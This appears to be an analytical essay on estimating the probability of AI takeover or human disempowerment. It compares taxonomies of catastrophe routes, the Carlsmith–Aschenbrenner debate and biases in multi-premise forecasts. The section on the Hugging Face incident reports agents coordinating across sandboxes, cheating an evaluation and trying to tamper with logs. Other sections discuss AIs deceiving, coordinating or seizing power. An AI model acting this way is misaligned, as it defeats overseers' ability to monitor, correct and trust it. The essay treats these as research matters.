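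The first irreversible step is hardest to find when humans lose influence gradually. Two people could agree on every event in such a future and still disagree by thirty years about when humans lost their last chance to regain influence. The disagreement matters only if something happened in those thirty years that would change which route the future belongs to, such as one AI seizing power. In that case, a forecaster should choose one route and note the reason. The forecaster can also split the future's probability between the two routes, as long as the parts add up to the original amount.

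### Thousands of copies, one system or many?

The first two questions in the partition require a way to count AI systems. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each with its own task and information. If the copies take power together, it isn't obvious whether one system has taken power or thousands have.

Carlsmith's distinctions in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* help here. He separates several kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

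- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents.
- Coordination: a set of agents could take over by working together, and would be able to do so if they tried.
- Short-term correlation: if a set of agents all sought power within a fairly short period, nearly all humans would be disempowered, even if the agents did not coordinate.
- Long-term correlation: the same, but over a longer period.

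Thousands of copies of an AI could fit any of these descriptions. Their advantage is unilateral if they act as a single agent, and it comes from coordination if they are separate agents that can plan together. Copies that never communicate could still all seek power in the same month, because the same training gave them the same tendencies. The descriptions also overlap, since an AI that could take over alone could usually also do it with a partner. A forecaster who added their probabilities would therefore count some futures more than once.

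The number of copies is a poor guide to how much they can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that copies need computing power, energy and permissions, and may coordinate badly. It also notes that systems built on the same model can share a weakness. A fault that makes one copy seek power may therefore be present in all of them, which is a reason for concern however the copies are counted.

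Suppose AI systems seize power in eight of a hundred futures:

- In two, one program controls everything.
- In two, thousands of copies of one model obey a common command.
- In one, thousands of copies of one model cooperate, but each decides for itself.
- In two, models from different developers cooperate, and any of them could leave.
- In one, models from different developers fight each other while humans lose out.

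| What counts as one system | Single dominant system | Several systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each running copy | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Each model, with all its copies | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Everything under one command | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Everything that cooperates | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The share of risk attributed to a single dominant system ranges from a quarter to seven eighths, even though predictions of what will happen stay the same.

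The partition works best if everything under one command counts as one system, meaning that a single decision-making process can settle what all the parts do, even when some of them would prefer something else. Copies of a model that obey such a process are one actor, as are models from rival companies once they have merged under it, but copies that could each refuse are separate actors. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which can include cultures that merely share the same values. It makes it easier to notice futures in which AIs agree about humans but could still come into conflict with each other.

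Changing how AI systems are counted shouldn't change the total probability of catastrophe, but it can by accident. Suppose a forecaster expects a dominant system in 40 of a hundred futures and gives AI a 20% chance of taking power in those. She expects several systems in the other 60 and gives AI a 5% chance there. Her total is 8 + 3 = 11%. She then decides to count thousands of copies of one AI as independent systems, which moves ten of the 40 futures into the second group. If she still applies 5% to that group, her total falls to 6 + 3.5 = 9.5%, although only the classification has changed.

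If the ten futures were as risky as the rest of their old group, their takeover risk should stay at 20%. The 70 futures with several systems then contain five takeovers, or about 7%, and the total stays at 11%. To conclude that independent copies are less dangerous than she had thought, she would need evidence about how they behave, which the new label doesn't provide.

### How published taxonomies divide the cases

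Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, presents the published division closest to this one. It is a tree in which users enter their own probabilities. The tree first separates worlds by whether AI makes catastrophe more likely, then separates dangers by whether they come from a single AI or several.

A follow-up post, also called *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, describes the branches as "independent and mutually exclusive". In probability theory, two events with nonzero probability cannot be both, because when one of two mutually exclusive events happens, the chance of the other drops to zero. The tree only needs branches that are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

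The definitions leave a gap, however. The post's multipolar branch applies when no single system affects the probability of catastrophe more than all the others combined. The post describes a dominant AI as either the only capable system or one that can neutralise the rest. An AI that accounted for 60% of the danger but could not neutralise its rivals would fit neither description. Human misuse also appears in both branches. The single-AI branch includes an AI that gives weapons to a rogue nation, and the multipolar branch includes paranoia among nations with capable AI. These cases do not overlap, but the tree gives no separate figure for human misuse.

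Sotala divides the routes to catastrophe by how much power an AI needs before it becomes dangerous. Besides a decisive strategic advantage, he describes a major strategic advantage, which is enough power to threaten society with a catastrophe. He defines a catastrophe as serious harm to people's well-being across the world and at least ten million deaths. He observes that whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

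Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, also explains why an AI might act before it could dominate the world. If two AIs are both preparing a takeover, each risks losing to the other by waiting. An AI with a 10% chance of success today would do better to act now if waiting a year would cut that chance to 5%. An AI might also have no wish to rule and act only to become more autonomous or to protect itself from stronger AIs. Sotala therefore warns against looking only at AIs that gain a decisive advantage.

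The lower threshold includes futures that a requirement for world domination would miss. For example, an AI could kill everyone and destroy itself without ever having controlled the world, which the partition above counts under "other". But the lower threshold also includes many disasters that people would survive with their influence intact. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and left humans in charge. In one of Sotala's scenarios, desperate AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them, which would not be disempowerment.

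Using Sotala's threshold in an estimate of disempowerment therefore also requires the chance that such a disaster leads to permanent disempowerment. Sotala suggests one way it could, which is that the turmoil might weaken institutions and make another out-of-control AI project more damaging. If a disaster of this size had a 20% probability and one in twenty led to permanent disempowerment, it would add one percentage point to the estimate, provided no other route already included those futures. The two thresholds also overlap as defined, because any AI that could dominate the world could also kill ten million people. "Major" has to mean "major but not decisive" to separate them.

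Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide a narrower event, the killing of all or almost all humans. They call the omnicide unintentional if no intent to kill was behind it. Otherwise, they classify it by who had the intent, considering human states, human institutions, human individuals and AI in that order. A future that fits more than one category goes into the earliest. An omnicide counts as intentional even if someone set out to kill only a few people and almost everyone died as a result.

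They illustrate each category with a story. The table sorts the stories by the first irreversible step.

| Story | Critch and Tsimerman's category | Route in the partition |
|---|---|---|
| Robots take over work and politics, farming becomes unprofitable and people starve | Unintentional | Gradual loss |
| Automated drone fleets turn border incidents into a world war | States | Human misuse or war |
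| A robotics company fighting a government releases deadly pathogens | Institutions | Human misuse or war |
| Terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds | Individuals | Human misuse or war |
| Two AI systems take over the internet, win a war and later use humans as raw material | AI | Several systems |

Three of their five categories fall under a single route here, while their AI category would include takeovers by one system and by many. Their taxonomy is useful for knowing whose intentions to guard against, but it can't show how much of the risk depends on a dominant system.

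The last story also tests the rule for counting systems. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a copy of a more general AI. It then asks the copy to take over the internet and give the social media AI similar abilities. Critch and Tsimerman call the resulting government an oligarchy. If either AI could still refuse to follow the other, they count as two systems. If the copy has to do whatever the social media AI asks, both are under one command and the story moves to the "single dominant system" category.

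Critch and Tsimerman say their categories cover every omnicide. This seems right, since an intent to kill was either present or not, but it can be hard to tell which. In the last story, the AIs use people as building material and fuel, so the killing could be a by-product of industry, much as starvation is in the first story. Someone who saw it that way would class the omnicide as unintentional, and doubtful cases tend to land in that category because it comes first. Critch and Tsimerman also leave two larger gaps deliberately. They exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and they do not address the loss of human influence unless it leads to mass death.

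*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, includes those survivors. It combines extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment into one event, E, and asks whether a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, C, also happens:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The first part equals the probability of the catastrophe times the chance that it ends in at least one of the three outcomes. If the catastrophe has a 10% probability and, should it happen, a 70% chance of avoiding all three outcomes, the first part is 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 3%. If the second part, slow disempowerment without such a catastrophe, has a probability of 2%, the total is 5%. The Sienickis warn that leaving out the second part means assuming it is zero.

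Every future either contains the catastrophe or doesn't, so the two parts cannot overlap or leave anything out. The three outcomes inside E can overlap, because extinction also means losing influence, so adding their separate probabilities would count some futures more than once. The forecaster also has to define the catastrophe precisely, because a stricter definition, such as a billion deaths instead of a hundred million, might change the parts from 3% and 2% to 2% and 3%, while the total stays at 5%.

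The division depends on how the loss comes about, so either part can involve one AI or many. A single system might conquer the world in a devastating war or persuade people to hand it over peacefully. Classifying futures by their first irreversible step can give a different result. If humans gradually lost all influence by 2060 and a catastrophe killed most of them in 2070, the future would contain both E and C and belong to the first part, although the catastrophe did not cause the loss of influence. Classified by its first irreversible step, that future would belong to gradual loss. The Sienickis recognise this problem and say that two things both happening is not enough to show that one led to the other.

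## Judging the risk in a world of many comparable systems

Suppose a forecaster expects no dominant system in 60 of 100 futures and has so far treated all 60 as safe. Giving catastrophe a 2% chance in those futures would raise her total estimate by 1.2 percentage points, and a 20% chance would raise it by 12. How much her estimate changes depends on P(catastrophe | no dominant system). Carlsmith and one of his reviewers argued about much the same question in 2021, and their exchange covers most of the reasons for a low or a high value.

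### Rivals as a check

Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for three of the six premises, but thought people could correct misaligned AI much more easily than the report assumed.

He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. China, in his view, is a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet it has not taken over the world. Amazon has great power and its own goals, but society more or less keeps it useful. He expects the same of AI, because a misaligned system would appear in a world already full of other capable AIs, including specialised ones for cyber defence, and people could tell one system to fight another. The United States, for example, would have very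 strong reasons to make sure its military AI defended against China's.

Aschenbrenner thought this check could fail in two ways. One is a sudden leap in capability, often called "foom", that puts one AI far ahead before anyone can respond. The other is long-run, correlated deception, in which many AIs behave well in testing and through years of use until together they control the armies and infrastructure. He found the second implausible because all the AIs would have to go wrong in a similar way from the start, without any of them exposing the others. Foom would produce a dominant system, so if his argument is right, only deception could defeat the check in a world of many comparable systems.

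His overall estimate was about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, but the check from rivals explains only part of the gap. He gave 20% to premise 5, that the power-seeking scales to permanent disempowerment, where Carlsmith gave 40%, which halves the total. He also gave 25% instead of 65% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, and 50% instead of 95% to disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. With Carlsmith's figure for feasibility, his total would have been about 1.3%.

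The 20% also covers less than Carlsmith's 40%, because Aschenbrenner mostly left out takeovers by AI that is only subtly misaligned, such as one that maximises GDP and neglects opera. He expected people to fight much harder against an AI with terrible goals, so he thought most AIs that did take over would be only subtly misaligned. An estimate of disempowerment based on his 20% should therefore be higher, since disempowerment includes these milder takeovers.

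Rivals can also make an AI less likely to try for power. In an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith compares an AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run, and if she fails, the police may catch her. She would like the money but might well stay honest because she is happy enough in her job, dislikes stealing or fears getting caught.

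An AI with a decisive strategic advantage hardly needs to consider failure, and if it objects to one way of taking over, it can probably find another. Even a slight preference for having power could be enough to make it try. An AI among equals has more to lose by trying, so a forecaster can't assume it will try to take over just because power would be useful to it.

### Systems that fail together

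Carlsmith, replying in the margins of the review, thought Aschenbrenner's argument was aimed at the claim that a single AI would become much more capable than everyone else. He was concerned instead that misaligned AIs in general would outmatch humans and the tools humans can control. If that happened, competition between the AIs would not protect people.

Carlsmith compares humans to chimpanzees, who gain no power from the rivalry between people. He also imagines a world of powerful AIs that each maximise clicks on a different website, where the AIs are evenly matched and hold each other in check but no human institution can keep up with them. The Amazon example doesn't cover this case, because the courts, customers and competitors that restrain Amazon consist of people about as capable as its managers.

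The comparison shows that a balance of power among AIs could leave humans with nothing. It is weaker evidence that this will happen. Chimpanzees did not design humans, test them before release or own the buildings they ran in. Carlsmith accepts that such advantages matter and describes two ways in which people might remain competitive:

- They could build aligned AI that is as capable as the misaligned kind.
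- They could rely on other advantages, such as existing armies, control of computing power, and misaligned AIs that people manage to put to useful work anyway.

Carlsmith thinks the first would be excellent but may be too hard. He regards the second as a temporary fix at best if AI keeps improving, and much of Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on it. If those other advantages lasted 15 years and people needed 10 to learn how to align the most capable systems, the temporary fix would be enough. If people needed 30 years, it would only delay the loss of power.

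They also disagreed about whether many different AIs would go wrong together. Carlsmith pointed to an obvious common cause. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, every developer who builds them builds misaligned ones. The same could happen if a method exists but works only on weaker systems, or costs so much that companies using it fall behind. He found correlated misalignment very plausible. He also expected a lot of deception, but did not assume that the AIs would plan it together from the start.

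An invented example shows when the correlation matters. Five developers each release a powerful AI, and each AI has a 40% chance of being misaligned. In the middle column, these chances are independent. In the right-hand column, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody knows how to align such systems, in which case each AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned. If the method is known, the chance is 15%, so the average is still 40%.

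| Misaligned AIs needed for humans to lose power | Chance of having that many, if independent | Chance with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 92% | 70% |
| At least three | 32% | 35% |
| All five | 1% | 20% |

If a single aligned AI could protect everyone, the common cause makes the dangerous case about twenty times as likely. If three misaligned AIs could overpower the other two, it makes almost no difference. If one misaligned AI could do irreparable harm alone, for example by releasing a pathogen, independent failures are worse than correlated ones, because at least one AI is more likely to be misaligned. A forecaster therefore has to decide how many aligned AIs it would take to protect people before judging how much correlation should raise her estimate. The percentages are only the chances that enough AIs are misaligned, and those AIs might still fail to take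 power.

Carlsmith saw some comfort in worlds where AI improves slowly and no system leads. In those worlds, he expected complicated bargaining between people and misaligned AIs of moderate power, rather than one bloc of AIs united against humanity.

### Global vulnerability conditions

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for a broad class of situations in which humans keep their power only because they restrict what AIs can do, because the AIs choose not to seek power, or both. A bank would be in a similar position if its clerks could empty the vault whenever the alarm failed. The money might stay there for decades, but only because of the alarm and the clerks' honesty.

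The extreme case is one AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but people could also be vulnerable to several AIs that work together or that act separately. In Carlsmith's example of AIs acting separately, company A's AI goes rogue and people ask company B's AI to help stop it. Company B's AI then goes rogue too, though neither AI has helped the other or expected its help.

Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but his reason makes the broader condition harder to avoid. He expects other powerful AIs to be what stops the first superintelligence from taking over, by improving security, watching for suspicious behaviour and giving rival projects comparable power. Having more AIs would protect people from any one of them, but if those AIs could themselves become dangerous, people would be relying on them not to team up with the superintelligence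 or stop following instructions.

He also lists sources of protection that don't depend on possibly dangerous AI agents. People could use AI that doesn't pursue goals, or whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead, to look for weaknesses in software or judge whether an action is suspicious. Ordinary tools and human effort could help, and in some areas defence may be easier than attack. Even so, he thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

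Humans can be vulnerable to AI without losing power, so a forecaster needs to estimate both how likely humans are to become vulnerable and how likely they are to lose power if they do. Suppose one AI has a decisive strategic advantage in 30 of a hundred futures, and humans lose power in 12 of them. In another 50, humans are vulnerable only to several AIs, and they lose power in five. The remaining 20 are safe, so the total probability of catastrophe is 17%. If the forecaster concludes from Carlsmith's argument that ten of the 20 safe futures are also vulnerable to several AIs, and she keeps the same one-in-ten risk for them, her total rises by one percentage point.

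She might have good reason to put that risk well below the 40% for a single dominant AI, because a takeover by several AIs requires more to go wrong. Carlsmith himself sets out the extra conditions. All the AIs needed for the takeover have to be misaligned. If they cooperate, they must be able to coordinate, and must prefer sharing power with each other to a deal that leaves people with a meaningful share. If they act separately, they may all have to go rogue within a fairly short time, because otherwise people could deal with one before the next goes rogue.

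His typology counts each running copy of an AI as a separate AI, so a takeover by copies that all obey one command would count as coordinated. Anyone who takes a probability of coordinated takeover from the typology should first move such cases to the "single dominant system" route.

### Evidence from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

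About 1,200 agents took part in the communication, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. Each ran in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

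The incident is evidence about one of Carlsmith's extra conditions, the ability to coordinate. Keeping agents in separate environments is an obvious way to stop them from working together, and here it failed on a large scale. Anyone who thought coordination was unlikely because agents would be kept separate should raise their estimate of it. For example, a forecaster might give AIs a 50% chance of being able to coordinate, a 20% chance of attempting a takeover if they can, and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of a successful takeover. If she raises the first number to 90% because of the incident, the result rises to 9%.

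She has much less reason to change the other two numbers. The agents came from one developer and were taking the same evaluation, so a cheat that helped one could help the rest. AIs from rival companies or hostile armies would have more to disagree about, and Aschenbrenner's argument was mainly about AIs like those.

The incident also can't show how likely permanent disempowerment is, or whether people could stop much more capable agents that already ran armies and power grids. The agents were trying to fool a scoring system, which is very different from governing people, and afterwards outside investigators could study what they had done.

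How people respond may matter more than what the agents did. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Aschenbrenner had imagined that a frightening failure would lead to a moratorium, during which people could use narrower AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith doubted that the world would agree to one, and thought there might be few AIs capable enough to cause that much alarm but too weak to succeed. If the incident leads to lasting safeguards, it could lower the risk, even though it showed that agents can coordinate.

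### Losing influence without a takeover

Many systems could also leave humans powerless without seizing anything. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this scenario in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first half, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, but much worse at achieving what they want, such as safety. As AI does more of society's work, people gradually lose the ability to steer towards anything they can't measure. In the second half, AIs that seek influence spread through the economy, and a shock such as a war sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. The first half belongs under "gradual loss" in the partition and the second under "several systems".

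Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) gives another account. In it, companies automate their management as well as their workforce, and the automated companies increasingly trade with each other. Human-run companies can't compete, and people can't agree on how to stop the process. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, and making each AI obey the company that owns it would not necessarily prevent it.

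*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) builds on both kinds of story. It begins with a multipolar world in which people and their institutions hold power, and change is slow enough for them to follow. AI then causes several harms at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and a growing concentration of wealth. These harms are worse together than they would be separately, because each can weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment causes unrest, emergencies use up the state's resources, and disinformation makes it hard to agree on what is wrong. Rich people may also escape most of the harm and see little reason to act.

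Bales sees three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Because any group that refused would fall behind, competing groups could hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody could step in. Or AIs could seize power from a society too weak to resist, and they wouldn't need to be as capable or ambitious as they would to take over today. A world that starts without a dominant system could therefore end up with one, so a forecaster who assigns a low risk to "multipolar worlds" has to say how long they stay multipolar.

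Bales argues that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve attention. His argument is a reason to assign these routes a probability above zero, but it gives a forecaster little help in estimating how far above, because he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. For instance, he sets aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the most detailed mechanism, a weakening of the feedback between citizens and government. Once AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, a government can ignore its citizens and still function. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the paper's predictions for three areas. In the economy, AI replaces people in jobs and in business decisions. In culture, AI-generated content changes which ideas spread and may exploit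 human weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy that doesn't need democratic participation. Losses in one area can make it harder to resist in another, for example when people without economic power try to influence an election.

One objection is that people can lose their jobs without losing their power. Pensioners don't work, but they vote and own shares. If people still owned the companies and controlled the governments, they could ask honest AI advisers where things were heading and change course. This requires courts, property rights and elections to keep working when humans contribute almost nothing to the economy, and keeping control would be harder if AIs gained rights and property of their own. In a discussion of the paper, one of its co-authors expected the assumption about AI rights to matter most and to start failing first, but could also picture serious disempowerment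 without any of the critics' assumptions failing completely.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two other objections. The first is that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. This can lower an estimate of existential catastrophe, but not an estimate of disempowerment. The second is that people may be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. This would lower both estimates, but only if people notice the problems while they can still act.

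Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. People organise, protest and elect governments that change direction. They also act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A society that expected to lose control to AI might react long before it happened, so he thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

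A forecaster who agrees should lower her estimate for gradual loss, but her total may fall by less, or not at all. Jedlička thinks the fight over AI could itself cause the most serious disruptions. Suppose she had given gradual loss 4 points and the objection persuaded her to remove 3. She might assign two of those points to safe futures and the third to a war from which human influence never recovers. The third point would then move to "human misuse or war", and her total would fall by two points.

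Even people who take the mechanism seriously are unsure how likely it is. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about the likelihood of the various scenarios, partly because they are hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI.

### When a chokepoint is enough

The arguments so far involve AIs that outmatch people in general. Someone who controls a chokepoint could be quite weak in every other way, but would have to meet three conditions to disempower humanity permanently.

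- No substitute: people can neither do without the resource nor produce it some other way.
- No recapture: nobody can take it back through force, law, hacking or a revolt among the holder's own staff.
- Lasting control: both of these stay true indefinitely, whatever people invent and whoever inherits the resource.

In his review, Aschenbrenner treated computing power as a chokepoint that would protect people. If a misaligned AI started to take over, he argued, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the AI's data centres. Carlsmith replied that an AI needs far less computing power to run than to train, and could make its software more efficient. It could also buy or steal computing power, or persuade people to provide it. Those in charge might be unsure what was happening inside a data centre, or consider the consequences of intervening too severe.

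Many of Carlsmith's points would also apply to a company that tried to rule the world through a monopoly on chips. Its customers could get more out of their old chips, steal new ones or keep running the AI they already had. A forecaster who thinks control of computing power would reliably stop a rogue AI should therefore worry more about who holds that control.

However, stopping a rogue AI might take a few months of control, while permanent disempowerment requires control that never ends. If the monopoly had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century.

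Force is also less useful against a chokepoint than Aschenbrenner's point about missiles suggests. Governments could bomb a rogue AI's data centres and manage without them, but bombing the data centres that ran their own hospitals, farms and water supply would hurt their own people, and whoever controlled them would know this. A chokepoint would therefore be most dangerous if people could neither live without it nor seize it intact.

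Neither Carlsmith's premises nor Aschenbrenner's review includes a separate probability for this route, so a forecaster who starts from them has to estimate one. She might give a 10% chance that someone uses AI to gain control of a resource everybody needs. If she then gives 30% to there being no substitute, 40% to recapture failing and 25% to the control lasting, the product is 0.3%. If she instead gives the four steps 20%, 50%, 60% and 50%, the product is 3%. Neither set of numbers is obviously unreasonable, so the tenfold difference is a fair indication of the estimate's uncertainty.

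The conditions also depend on each other. A holder that can defend its factories against an army can probably also stop anyone from building new ones, so recapture should be more likely to fail if no substitute exists. Multiplying the probabilities that each condition would have on its own would therefore probably give too low a result.

A temporary chokepoint can still matter because it could give an AI or a government the time and money to take over the world by other means. This is a reason to assign a higher probability to takeover by those means.

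## Getting probabilities from people without biasing the total

The chokepoint estimates of 0.3% and 3% came from multiplying four guesses. To get a total, a forecaster would add the result to her estimates for the other routes. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to lower the total, and adding up many routes tends to raise it, even if she has learned nothing new about AI.

Forecasters who stop requiring that a single system dominate are especially prone to this bias, because they often change the form of the estimate too. Suppose a forecaster used to give six premises 60% each and multiply them, for a total of 4.7%. She now gives six routes to catastrophe 2% each and adds them, for a total of 12%. Her estimate has more than doubled, but perhaps only because 60% seemed cautious for each premise and 2% seemed cautious for each route.

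### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, so the chance of getting through all six was about 2%. When the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had got through four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

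Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate in this way tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't fully assume that the earlier stages happened. Someone who pictures Trump after four victories should also picture a stronger candidate than they had taken him for. This is hard even for people who know the rule, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.
- They treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
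- They prefer probabilities in the middle of the range, so more stages mean a lower total. A 74% chance of getting through the last two stages requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and a forecaster who gave those numbers would sound overconfident.

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct, and Trump's nomination is only one case. Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate of Trump's chances might not have been crazy in 2015. His advice never to reason this way is harder to defend. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Readers objected that he hadn't shown where Kaufman went wrong, and one participant in the discussion recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time. Kaufman's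 *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes the fallacy as a way to "screw up predictive modeling", which suggests that the method can be used properly. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) sides with Yudkowsky and claims that the method gives systematically low answers to questions such as whether AI will take over, though its author is only 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

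One reader found a likely mistake in Kaufman's numbers. The numbers implied only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the best explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody learns to revive people. Most of the later probabilities should therefore be higher.

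The same reasoning applies to AI. If misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that companies and governments are bad at heeding warnings, and therefore more likely to fail again when the systems go further. Carlsmith has said he was considering revising his probability for premise 5 because of a similar link.

### What survival requires

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism of Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people give about 50% to each of n premises, the total is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these values, and Soares worried that it reflected the method more than the evidence.

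Soares's own answers give some idea of how much the method matters. He assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version, for a total of 77%. His quick guesses for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%, and he suspected that he too had failed to raise the later numbers enough. Doubling the number of premises lowered his total by only 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart. Most of that gap comes from disagreements about AI. For instance, Soares expected powerful AI sooner and thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

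Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe the outcome that has to satisfy all the conditions. He thinks it should be survival, which needs many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is good at it (60%). Multiplying these cautious-looking numbers gives a 22.5% chance of survival, which would put catastrophe at 77.5%.

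Carlsmith found this helpful, but replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might need less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose people had a 40% chance of surviving in futures where at least one condition fails, and were sure to survive in the rest. The chance of survival would then be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%.

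The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, had a related worry that matters more when there are many AI systems. He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask how likely a particular system or group of systems is to take over, and so to underestimate how many people might deploy one. If 30 developers each had an independent 2% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 45%. Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that put them well on the way to winning. For humanity, such a position would be one in which nobody is going to deploy AI that disempowers people.

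Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would involve too many other issues, such as the misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes has to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them. A forecaster can follow his advice by asking what conditions would keep people in control, and how likely people are to reach and maintain those conditions. This doesn't require estimating everything that makes a future good.

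### Shorter arguments

One remedy would be to use fewer premises or ask for the total directly, but Carlsmith warns that a short argument can hide how many conditions it requires. For example, the answer to "Will AI disempower humanity by 2070?" is yes only if somebody builds the AI, it turns out misaligned and people fail to stop it. A forecaster who answers in one step could easily forget one of these conditions.

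In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities here correctly gives a tiny number, because the events are separate. He thinks an argument should have about as many premises as there are separate things to be uncertain about. If a common cause, such as a fast take-off or general incompetence in society's response, links several premises, he would make that cause its own premise.

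His three-premise version also comes to about 5%. If he had just written down middling numbers, halving the number of premises should have made the total several times higher. This is weak evidence, though, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent between versions. They are still slightly inconsistent. The short version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every future the long one covers and some others, and should be at least as probable. Yet its numbers multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long version. The difference is too small to matter, but it shows that people can contradict themselves slightly even when they are checking for consistency.

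The other reviews of Carlsmith's report are only a limited test of whether splitting the question into premises biases the total. Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises and an overall probability. For eight of them, the overall figure is roughly the product of the six, so they probably just multiplied, and we can't tell what they would have said if asked for the total directly. The ninth, Kokotajlo, gave six numbers that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. He had raised the multiple stage fallacy as a concern, but his higher figure may also include catastrophes that don't fit the premises, so we can't attribute all 21 points to bias.

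### Good Judgment's two totals

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters how likely Carlsmith's premises were, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Good Judgment took the median of the final forecasts on each question.

| Premise | Median | Product of medians so far |
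|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all humans | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

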